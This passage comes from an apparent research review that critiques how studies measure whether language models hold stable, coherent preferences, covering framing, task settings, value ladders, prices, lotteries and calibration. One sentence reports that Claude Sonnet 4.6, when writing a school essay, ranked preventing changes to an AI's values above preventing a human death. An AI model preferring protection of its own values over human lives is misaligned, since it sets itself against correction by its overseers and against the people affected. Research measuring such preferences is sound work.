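
The paper reports strong correlations between the scores in every case. It also tracks the scores of seven outcomes at ten points as more of a log is added to the prompt. For GPT-4o mini, the trend lines were nearly flat, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

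Their framing test is mostly a test of paraphrase in the sense used here, since the reworded questions don't change the emphasis. They also compared the correlations with those of randomly generated scores, which is an easy baseline to beat because any two respondents that prefer saving lives to losing money will have correlated scores. In a separate test, a model answered in the role of various American politicians. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. So even a correlation of 0.98 could come from two different but like-minded respondents. A harder test would check whether GPT-4o's scores in French are closer to its scores in English than to another model's.

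More recent evidence also suggests that paraphrase matters little for larger models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries under several wordings, and the wording had a statistically significant effect on its choices in 3 of 30 tests (10%). If wording had no effect, about 5% of tests would still be significant by chance, and a set of 30 independent tests would produce three or more significant results about one time in five.

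Answer format can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer scale and, separately, switched between numeric and text answers. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. The format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Whether a model's opinions appear closer to one country's than another's could therefore depend on which end of the scale came first.

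Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so an average shift of 0.114 is equivalent to moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. This is a substantial instability, but national averages are much smoother than one person's answers, and one person's answers might also shift this much when the format changes.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly, using job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated them. Across six cultural dimensions, changing the number of points on the rating scale had effect sizes of 0.03 to 0.09. Asking for reasoning before the rating had effect sizes of 0.02 to 0.77. The largest was for whether the models favoured a long-term or a short-term outlook. The effect sizes come from two different formulas, so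 they are only roughly comparable, but the difference at the upper end is large.

Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. For what became their most cited result, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forces a choice, and again found a ranking. On a five-point scale, which adds a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair.

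They conclude that the ranking is a product of the question format. The ranking is at least clearly absent in some formats. But a developer would also train a model to answer "no preference" on this topic, and the model could still have a slight lean when it gives that answer. The result covers one model and one sensitive subject. *Whose Facts Win?* tested preferences between conflicting sources of information and found that their order mostly stayed the same when models could decline to choose.

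### Emphasis

It is less obvious whether stable values should ignore emphasis. Emphasis adds no facts, but in ordinary conversation people use it to show what they consider important. Hwang and colleagues (May 2026) measured how much emphasis changes decisions, using paraphrases as the baseline. They collected 24,070 scenarios with two options each, from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles.

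The scenarios were framed in three ways. Value framing retells the story to emphasize a value, such as safety or free expression, that supports one option. Time framing describes one option by its immediate effects and the other by its long-run effects. Vivid framing turns one option into an action scene. Each verdict is the majority of ten answers at temperature 0.7. The table gives the flip rates, with paraphrase rates in brackets.

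| Model | Value framing | Time framing | Vivid framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% (18.0%) | 30.2% (23.3%) | 17.4% (18.5%) |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% (21.4%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 8.6% (11.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.2% (21.5%) | 37.9% (19.8%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Across six models, the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by an average of 0.213 for value framing, 0.086 for time framing and about 0 for vivid framing. The paper's headline figure, an average flip rate of 28.6%, overstates the effect of emphasis because it doesn't subtract this baseline. The paraphrase flip rates include sampling noise, which stays high on close pairs even with ten runs per verdict.

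The framings also always pushed against the model's first choice. If the model had chosen to remove a post, the value framing favoured leaving it up. The excess of 0.213 therefore measures how often emphasis can overturn a choice when it is deliberately placed on the other option. Emphasis that varied at random would often support the original choice and cause fewer flips.

Some of the framings seem to change the facts as well as the wording. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate how well each text preserved the facts, and they present three examples that received the highest possible score. In one, the original says that sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster, while the framed version says that this is the only way to prevent it and omits the cost to the child's family. In another, an option to fund a community's immediate needs becomes an option to fund its enduring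 needs. A model that changes its choice after such edits may be responding to the changed facts rather than the framing.

This problem with time framing is clearest in medical triage, where urgency is often the deciding fact. The instructions told GPT-4.1 mini to treat changes in timing as framing. For Llama 3.1 8B, time framing flipped 78.8% of triage decisions, compared with 42.2% for paraphrases. On moral dilemmas, it flipped 11.5%, compared with 15.5% for paraphrases. Mistral 7B shows the same contrast, so for these two models, most of the excess flips from time framing over paraphrases come from the one domain where timing should matter. For Qwen 2.5 7B, time framing flipped clearly more decisions than paraphrases did in all four domains.

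Most of the models are small. The same order of framings appeared in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 70B, Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 86.1%. Unrelated answers would flip only about 50% of the time, so a rate this high implies a systematic reversal, either in the model's choices or in how its answers were matched to the options. Exact repeats of the original question would distinguish the two.

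Hwang and colleagues also propose a remedy that combines an instruction to rely on core values with changes to the model's internal activity. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate under value framing from 39.9% to 12.8%. That is below the 18.0% that paraphrases caused in the unmodified model, so the remedy may make the model less responsive to the text in general. A model could reach a flip rate of zero by ignoring the scenario, so a useful control is to change a fact that should reverse the decision, such as which patient is in danger, and check that the decision changes.

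### Deployment setting and answer length

People rarely ask a deployed model for its preferences in isolation. It makes choices while writing or advising, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* varies this setting. It presents the same choice either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A line before the question states the setting, and a line after the options instructs the model to reason within it. The model then writes up to 768 tokens before choosing. The study repeated the experiments with single-token answers and found the same broad patterns.

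In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, and choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the paraphrase test, the setting had a significant effect in 22 of 60 tests (also 37%), compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for temperature changes.

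These percentages count significant tests, so they depend on the number of repeats as well as the size of the shifts. With enough repeats, even a tiny shift would be significant in every test. But the shifts were systematic, with all five models favouring Global South countries more than their average when writing a video script, and Global North countries more when they had no task. An evaluation without a task therefore doesn't measure a model's average preferences across settings.

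The second experiment fitted Thurstone scores to choices between 50 outcomes, separately for each setting. The results from real models show the same pattern as the invented numbers in the table of eight outcomes. The rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of ten comparisons between settings. Taken individually, 21.9% of the comparisons were significant, and the average change was 2.5 places out of 50.

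Most of the stability came from comparisons between different kinds of outcome. Among outcomes about human lives in different regions, the correlation between two settings fell as low as 0.42 for Qwen3 30B. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three settings.

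Ratios of scores were less stable than ranks. The study divides the score of one outcome by that of another, with "no change" fixed at zero, to estimate how much of one the language model would trade for the other. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread is noise, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true ratio were the same in every setting, and dividing by a score near zero gives very large ratios. Fitting the scores five times to fresh answers from one setting would show how much spread noise alone produces.

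Changing the length of the answer can also change the values a researcher infers from a model. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) compared short answers from five models with long ones containing different numbers of arguments. The value preferences inferred from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, and so were those from long answers with different numbers of arguments. Training the models to follow human preferences improved consistency only modestly.

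This seems to contradict Moore and colleagues, who found large models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. But they compared the side a model took on the same question, which is easier to identify than the values behind a long argument. They also tested larger models than the 2026 study, which used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A weak correlation can also come from imprecise measurement. If half the variance in each measure is noise, two measures of identical values will correlate at only 0.5. Correlating two sets of answers of the same length would show how much of the weakness is due to length.

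### Is dependence on context a form of inconsistency?

One argument for treating a ranking that changes with the task as inconsistent is that the outcomes being ranked stay the same. A death averted in one region is the same event whether a model considers it during a school essay or a video script, so the task shouldn't affect its rank. If it does, whoever sets the task can determine the ranking, perhaps unknowingly. This also matters in practice because developers test models in a few settings and release them into many, and a result that holds only in the tested settings offers little assurance about the others.

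The counterargument is that the task changes what the model is choosing. When the choice comes up in the middle of a Reddit post, the model may pick option A because it suits the post, just as a speechwriter picks arguments that suit a client without changing her own views. This is especially likely with the video script, because the model writes it in the user's voice. Moore and colleagues note that changing answers can be desirable, for example when a model simulates a varied population. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* acknowledges that it can't separate a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in what the model thinks the user expects.

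The results on factual questions weaken this defence. Sensible adaptation to an audience should affect opinions much more than facts, but the setting had a significant effect in 31% of the tests on factual traits, not far below the 40% for subjective ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, rankings by life expectancy differed significantly between settings in 6 of 10 comparisons. However, the gap in rank between the Global North and South moved by only 0.4 places on factual traits, compared with 1.9 on subjective ones, so the systematic part of the shift does seem to be mostly about opinion.

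Whatever causes a model's rankings to differ between settings, a ranking from one setting is poor evidence about close choices in another. But the cause matters to someone who wants to know whether the model has stable values. One way to investigate it is to keep the task in the prompt but ask, "Leaving the post aside, which outcome do you prefer?" If the rankings then agree across settings, the model was probably adapting its writing to its audience. If they still differ, the setting has changed what the model reports as its own preference, and writing for an audience no longer explains the difference.

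## Testing graded options, prices and lotteries

Scores can fit even an alphabetical ranking perfectly, so a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes is weak evidence about why a model ranks them as it does. A good fit also doesn't help predict choices about outcomes that aren't on the list. Mazeika and colleagues predicted choices on held-out pairs, but both outcomes in each pair already had scores from other comparisons.

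*Incoherent Values?* (June 2026) draws on this objection, which philosophers such as Yoaav Isaacs have raised, and tests for coherence in new cases. Suppose a model prefers a village clinic with basic equipment to a new museum. If it values the clinic for the usual reasons, it should also prefer a clinic with better equipment to the museum. This property is called monotonicity, and it means that making an option better never makes the model choose it less often.

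### Value ladders

*Incoherent Values?* uses the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, except those that differ only in quantity, such as sums of money, and all-or-nothing events, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 picked a property that makes it better or worse, then wrote three worse versions and three better ones. Together with the original in the middle, these form a ladder with seven rungs. For a clinic, the ladder might run from broken equipment to the best equipment in the country.

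GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. A ladder passed the first two checks if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher rung in at least 95% of 42 direct comparisons and put all seven rungs in the intended order when it saw them together. A third check looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. On this check, 9 ladders clearly passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers didn't reject the inconclusive ones, and 100 ladders remained after all three checks. Some rungs may therefore differ in unintended ways, which could give a model a good reason to prefer a lower rung.

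In the main experiment, every rung competed against the same 30 comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. Each ladder and statement together give a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, so each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotone, in the paper's terms, if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

The main score is the share of curves that meet this condition. A dip is a form of intransitivity. If a model prefers rung 5 to rung 4 but picks rung 4 over the museum more often than it picks rung 5 over the museum, its choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. If the dip takes the curve from above one half to below it, the majority choices also form a cycle, with rung 5 chosen over rung 4, rung 4 over the museum, and the museum over rung 5.

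A single small dip is enough to fail, so the researchers added three more lenient measures:

- Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that never falls (or never rises, if that fits better), and R² is the share of the variation that this curve explains.
- The Jonckheere-Terpstra test checks whether the individual answers show a statistically significant rise from the bottom rung to the top.
- A logistic regression predicts choices from the rung number and the comparison statement. The researchers fit it to 80% of the pairs and test it on the rest.

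The experiment covered ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning, which made 16 configurations. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. But on average only 59.5% of the curves against outside statements were monotone, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. On the lenient measures, the average R² was 0.932 and 77.2% of curves rose significantly. The regression also predicted held-out choices well, with an average AUC of 0.918. The AUC is the probability that the regression ranks a trial in which the model chose the ladder statement above one in which it didn't. Shuffling the rung numbers lowered the average AUC to 0.664.

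Mazeika and colleagues reported that coherence grows with scale, but monotonicity didn't follow that pattern. Without reasoning, the score rose from 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 54.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini, then fell to 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Monotone curves, without reasoning | Monotone curves, with reasoning | Significant rise, without reasoning | Significant rise, with reasoning |
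|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Reasoning made the three GPT-5.4 models much more monotone, had little effect on Opus and Nemotron, and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's monotonicity score by 8.8 points. The researchers conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. But in all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant rise, which suggests that the monotonicity score depends partly on something other than a response to better options.

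### How a flat curve can pass

The condition for monotonicity allows neighbouring rungs to tie, so a curve that never moves passes. The table gives four invented curves.

| Respondent | Win rates, from worst rung to best | Monotone? | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to improvements | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | No | 0.997 |
| Never picks the ladder's statement | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Undefined |
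| Always answers A | 0.50 on every rung | Yes | Undefined |
| Flips a coin | 0.50, 0.45, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 | No | 0.15 |

Only the first respondent clearly cares about improvements, and it fails. The two that pass ignore the rungs entirely. The coin-flipper ignores them too, but with 20 independent flips per rung it would produce a monotone curve only 0.2% of the time. A respondent that ignores the rungs is therefore scored as coherent if its win rate is constant, but usually as incoherent if its win rate varies randomly around one half.

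Noise also penalizes models that do respond. If the true win rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55 between two rungs, the measured rate will fall about 32% of the time with 20 independent trials on each rung, and a curve has six steps where this can happen.

*Incoherent Values?* used temperature 0, where repeating a question with the options in the same order mostly gives the same answer, so sampling noise was probably small and most win rates should be 0, 0.5 or 1. A rate of 0.5 means that the position of the options decided the choice. Wording can still cause dips, because each rung is a different sentence and a small change in words can tip a close choice. To measure this effect, a researcher could write seven paraphrases of one rung and treat them as a ladder. If these paraphrase ladders produced as many dips as the real ones, the dips would reflect instability under paraphrase rather than a failure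 to value improvements.

Temperature 0 also makes the trend test too lenient. Suppose a model accepts the ladder's statement only on the top rung, and only in one of the two orders. The test counts ten acceptances in 140 trials, all on the top rung, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times. But the trials provide only 14 separate observations with one acceptance, which would fall on the top rung by chance one time in seven.

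This leniency makes the results for Opus 4.6 more striking. With reasoning, it had the highest monotonicity score (80.1%) but the lowest share of significant rises (58.0%), so at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant rise. When win rates are all 0, 0.5 or 1, any passing curve that rose even once would count as significant, so most of that 22% must have been flat or nearly flat. The paper describes Opus's average curves as "notably flat", although Opus picked the higher rung in 98.2% of direct comparisons.

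The same effect might explain part of the gain from reasoning. If reasoning makes a model more certain that one topic matters more than another, more of its curves will stay at 0 or 1. The published averages can't show how much of the gain comes from this.

A flat curve can be sensible, as when a model prefers ending a war to every version of the clinic. But this comparison can't test monotonicity, because even a large improvement to the clinic shouldn't change the choice. A fairer score would leave out flat curves and report their number separately. An equivalent method is to also score every ladder in reverse order and subtract the result from the original score. Only flat curves pass in both directions, so the difference is the share of curves that rise without a dip.

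Some of the companion statistics in *Incoherent Values?* also reveal insensitivity. A logistic slope near zero means that the rung has little effect on the choice. The AUC after shuffling the rung numbers measures how well the comparison statements alone predict the choices, and the two Opus configurations had the highest values of the 16 (0.757 and 0.759). A count of dips too large to be noise, which the paper defines but doesn't include in its tables, would penalize small reversals less. R² is less helpful because a steadily falling curve, where better options win less often, also gets a perfect score. Even seven random values have an average R² of about 0.27 when the fit may only rise, and more when it may rise or fall.

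The paper also proposes resampling each curve from its observed win rates, and treats it as a sign of genuine violations if fewer than half of the resampled curves are monotone. But a respondent whose true win rate is one half on every rung would fail this test nearly every time, even though its true curve has no dip.

GLM-4.5 Base, a model without assistant training, had the lowest monotonicity score, 10.1%. This score is hard to compare with the others because the researchers calculated it from the probabilities of the model's answers. Probabilities almost never tie, so a tiny dip between two rungs can make a curve fail the test even if repeated answers would have shown it as flat. The paper's appendix attributes the low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of this model's curves rose significantly. Without GLM-4.5 Base, the average monotonicity score is 62.8%.

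The differences between topics are also uncertain. When models answered without reasoning, their average score was 68% on ladders about life and species, and about 40% each on personal freedom and religion. The researchers suggest that on contested topics, models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But there were only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so the low score for religion could be due to the wording of that ladder's seven sentences.

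Numerical options have given cleaner results than the ladders. Buchanan and Foster changed investment portfolios gradually and read the log-odds of each choice directly from the model. The log-odds moved smoothly and monotonically as the portfolios changed. The models also consistently respected stochastic dominance, which requires choosing a portfolio that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every possible level of return and more likely to reach some. But numbers make the better option obvious, and log-odds keep changing even when the model gives the same answer every time. The results may therefore be cleaner because models are more coherent about money, or just because their preferences about it are easier to measure.

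### Do stated prices add up?

Monotonicity tests check only the direction in which a choice changes. Preferences can pass these tests and still have inconsistent sizes, which matters if someone uses the scores to trade one thing for another. Prices make the sizes easier to test because every answer is in dollars.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a described person, such as a traveller whose main priority is a low fare, would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The results therefore concern the models' judgements about other people's preferences, not the models' own values. Several systems already use such judgements to choose products or rank options on a person's behalf.

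Ford and colleagues ask for prices in two ways. Let U(x) be the dollar value of item x to the person, compared with buying nothing. They assume that an offer of x at price p is worth U(x) − p, which economists call quasi-linear utility. In the first kind of question, the model states v(x), the highest price the person would pay for x. At that price the person gains nothing by buying, so U(x) − v(x) = 0 and v(x) = U(x).

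The second kind of question shows two offers, x at price p and y at price q. The model states the amount r that someone would have to add to the price of y to make the person indifferent between the offers. Indifference means that

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p

Solving for r and replacing each U with the stated price v gives the condition for consistency:

r = [v(y) − q] − [v(x) − p]

For example, a slow flight costs $300 and a fast one costs $420. The model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $380 for the slow flight and $530 for the fast one. The slow flight leaves the traveller $80 better off and the fast one $110 better off, so r, the price rise on the fast flight that would make the two equally good, should be $30. If the model's answer is −$20, meaning that the fast flight would have to become $20 cheaper, the two methods' results differ by $50 and favour different flights.

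Exchange payments must also add up. If the payment is $10 between the slow flight and a medium one, and $20 between the medium flight and the fast one, it should be $30 between the slow flight and the fast one. This is the same requirement as in the Hodge decomposition, where the values around a triad must sum to zero, but expressed in dollars.

Ford and colleagues tested both conditions on 300 questions, with 15 answers to each. They also gave each item a single dollar value, and fitted these values to reproduce all the average answers for the same person and product type as closely as possible. To estimate how much error would come from noise alone, they simulated answers that varied as much as the real ones but were centred on the fitted values, then fitted the values again. They did this separately for nine groups of questions, one for each person described.

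For five of the six models, no set of values fit any of the nine groups to within the noise. For Qwen 3.6 27B, four of the nine groups had no such fit. The table gives the typical error of the best fit as a percentage of the listed prices, and the share of comparisons that failed each condition.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Exchange payments disagree with each other | Exchange payments disagree with stated prices |
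|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% |

Qwen has the fewest significant disagreements but the largest error on hotels. Noisy answers make disagreements harder to detect, so a model can look more consistent in the last two columns because it is less precise. For a renter who wants a low rent, for example, GPT-5.5's error of $35 was far too large to be noise, while Qwen's error of $67 could easily have been noise.

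Noise also inflates the dollar error. If Q questions share k free values, and each question gets n independent answers with variance σ², then

expected squared error = (1 − k/Q) × σ²/n + average squared disagreement that would remain with unlimited answers

A group of 39 apartment questions has 21 free values. If the answers to each question had a standard deviation of $200, noise alone would cause an error of about $35. More answers per question would reduce this error but not the genuine disagreement.

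The hotel results look far worse than the others, but the hotel test was also harder to pass. It had three rooms, with ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, so three free values had to fit the answers to 23 questions. The flight test had 19 free values for 38 questions. The hotel prices were also extreme, with each room offered at $100, $550 and $1,000.

Prices in the hotel test were so far apart that even large errors rarely changed which room was the better deal. Across all six models, Ford and colleagues found that the two methods clearly favoured different rooms in one of 72 hotel comparisons. For flights, the errors were much smaller, but Opus 4.8 clearly reversed its choice in 5 of 18 comparisons and Llama in 4 of 18. The dollar error matters more to someone setting a price, and the reversal rate to someone choosing an option.

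Breaking a change into small steps made the errors larger. When Ford and colleagues added up payments along a path of two steps, the sum for GPT-OSS differed from the direct answer by 8.3% of the price on average. With 16 steps, it differed by 36.2%. For Opus 4.8, the error rose from 5.7% to 17.1%. There were only four such paths, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The errors may grow because models give small improvements a round minimum value. If a model values each small cut in flight time at $10 or more, 16 steps will add up to at least $160, however little time they save in total.

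The disagreement could also come from the wording, since each kind of question was worded only one way. Testing paraphrases of both would show whether the two methods disagree more than two versions of the same question do. The test also assumes quasi-linear utility, so a renter with a fixed budget could answer consistently and still fail it. Such a renter may value an extra $100 more at a rent of $3,400 than at $1,400. Ford and colleagues note that people's stated prices also depend on framing, and their study has no human participants to compare with the models.

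Another check compares buying and selling prices. Under quasi-linear utility, the most someone would pay for a mug equals the least they would accept to give it up. People usually ask for more than they would pay, which psychologists call the endowment effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in Qwen3 4B, whose selling prices were systematically below its buying prices. A trader who followed such prices might buy a mug for $12 and sell it for $9. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make them offer generous prices. If so, the gap would reflect that training rather than how much the model values the mug.

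### Lotteries and the independence axiom

A lottery gives each of several outcomes a stated probability. Let L, M and N be lotteries, and let αL + (1 − α)N stand for receiving L with probability α and N otherwise. The independence axiom requires that, for any α above zero and up to one,

L is at least as good as M exactly when αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N

The reasoning is that if N comes up, the choice between L and M made no difference, so N shouldn't affect that choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences follow expected utility if they satisfy this independence axiom, together with completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition. Each outcome then has a utility, and the best lottery is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

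The best-known violation is the Allais paradox, from the French economist Maurice Allais. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) gives the standard version:

| Problem | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: $1 million for certain | B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | C: 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | D: 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

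Many people choose A in the first problem and D in the second. Both options in the first problem include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Under expected utility theory, if the utility of nothing is zero, choosing A over B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Choosing D over C means the opposite, so no utility function allows both choices.

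Some theorists don't consider these choices inconsistent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the choices can satisfy independence if an outcome includes what the rejected option would have paid. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million then counts as a worse outcome than ending up with nothing in the second problem. The same defence could apply to a language model's choices. Researchers therefore need to decide what counts as an outcome before they test the axiom, or they can explain away almost any violation.

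Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four axioms. For independence, they compared a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after both were mixed with a third, and counted a violation if the preference reversed. One of their questions is a choice between a lottery with a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10, and another with a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10. The first is better whatever someone's attitude to risk, so a model can answer correctly just by comparing $30 with $20. Allais's problems are harder because neither option is better for every attitude to risk.

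The prompt also tells the model to maximise its monetary gain. In one example from the study, a Qwen3 8B model without this instruction reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" when choosing between $20 and $30, because it had no preferences and couldn't receive money. The instruction discourages such reasoning, but it replaces whatever preferences the model has with an assigned goal. In Allais's problems, the instruction would favour B and D, which have the higher average payouts. A model could then satisfy independence by doing the arithmetic correctly, and the result wouldn't show whether it has consistent preferences between, for example, lotteries over saving lives.

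Tak and colleagues found that models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. They report the rates for each axiom only in a chart, without exact figures. In separate tests without an instruction to maximise money, Qwen3 4B still almost always accepted a gamble if its average payout was higher than the certain amount and rejected it otherwise. This supports the view that it satisfies the axioms because it calculates averages.

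Value ladders would be better if, as in their continuity test, the right answer were clear at both ends. In that test, a model chooses between a certain $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, as p rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model should switch to the lottery exactly once. The lottery pays only $10 at 0% and always pays $30 at 100%, so a model that gives the same answer throughout is wrong at one end. If every comparison statement on a ladder were clearly better than the bottom rung and clearly worse than the top one, a flat curve would always be a failure there too.

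Random variation in answers makes the independence axiom harder to test than transitivity. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines how to test expected utility when choices are partly random. Suppose a model follows expected utility with Bradley-Terry noise, and L's utility exceeds M's by 2, so it picks L 88% of the time. Mixing each with N at α = 0.25 shrinks the difference to 0.5, and the model picks the mixture containing L only 62% of the time. If the researcher asks each question once, the answers will conflict 41% of the time, even though the model's utilities satisfy the axiom.

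Most of these conflicts will also go in one direction. The model will switch from L to M in 33% of cases and from M to L in 7%, which could easily look like a systematic bias. Comparing majority choices over many runs avoids this problem, because both majorities should favour L. Tak and colleagues instead avoid sampling noise by always taking the model's most likely next word.

The study also tested how emotions affect the results by telling models to act as if they felt fear, anger, joy or sadness. The average axiom score fell only modestly. But when told to act afraid, Qwen3 4B almost never gambled, even when the gamble had a clearly higher average payout. A model can therefore satisfy most of the axioms under two prompts and still make very different choices under one than under the other.

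## Testing calibration when no answer is correct

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers usually test language models in the same way, by comparing a model's confidence in its answers with how often those answers are right. This comparison can't be made for preferences, because they have no right answer. If a model assigns 90% confidence to preferring a museum to a library, no fact about either can show that the figure should have been 70%.

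The model's own choices can take the place of the truth. A researcher can:

- ask the model how confident it is in a choice, and count how often it makes the same choice again
- take the probability that a utility model predicts for a pair, and compare it with choices held out from the fitting
- read the probability that the model gives to the token (a word or letter) stating its choice, and compare it with the share of full answers that make this choice.

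Agreement is evidence of self-knowledge when the model itself states the probability, and it shows that a utility model fits well when that utility model predicts the probability. If the probability comes from a token, agreement shows only that two ways of reading out the same choice match.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The same scores work for all three comparisons. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins, such as all those between 60% and 70%. For bin k, let n_k be the number of predictions, f_k their average, and o_k the share of cases in which the predicted choice occurred. A reliability diagram plots o_k against f_k. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, where N is the total number of predictions:

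ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |f_k − o_k|

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average of (f − y)², where f is the prediction and y is 1 if the choice occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. If all the predictions in each bin are equal, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

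Here o is the overall share of predicted choices that occurred. The first part is called reliability, although a high value means poor calibration. The second is resolution, which is high when the predictions separate firm choices from shaky ones. The third, uncertainty, depends only on o.

Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence that it would repeat its choice, but repeats it 70% of the time. A second always reports 50% and chooses at random. A third reports 95% for half the pairs and 55% for the other half, and repeats its choices at those rates.

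| Respondent | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90%, repeats 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Says 50%, flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 95% or 55%, correctly | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The coin-flipper is perfectly calibrated but has no preferences, and its Brier score equals that of the overconfident model, which does have preferences. Only the third respondent's confidence separates its firm choices from its shaky ones, but ECE doesn't distinguish this respondent from the coin-flipper. Sampling noise also raises ECE. With 20 answers per bin and true probabilities near 0.7, even a perfectly calibrated respondent would have an ECE of about 0.08.

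Real models are bad at making random choices. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat for the result of a coin flip, both returned "heads" in every sample. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, instructed six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to pick one of two letters with a given probability. None did so reliably without a tool that supplied random numbers, and showing them their earlier choices didn't solve the problem. A model may therefore give a probability of 50% for a choice it makes every time.

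Averaging over both orders can hide this. One version of a game that Foster also tested gave the model no reason to favour either action. Gemma 4 31B, reasoning before it answered, chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first half the time, so the model chose each one exactly 50% of the time. A utility model that predicted 50% would have been perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, even though anyone who knew the order could have predicted every reply. Calibration therefore needs to be checked separately for each order.

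### Can a model predict its own choices?

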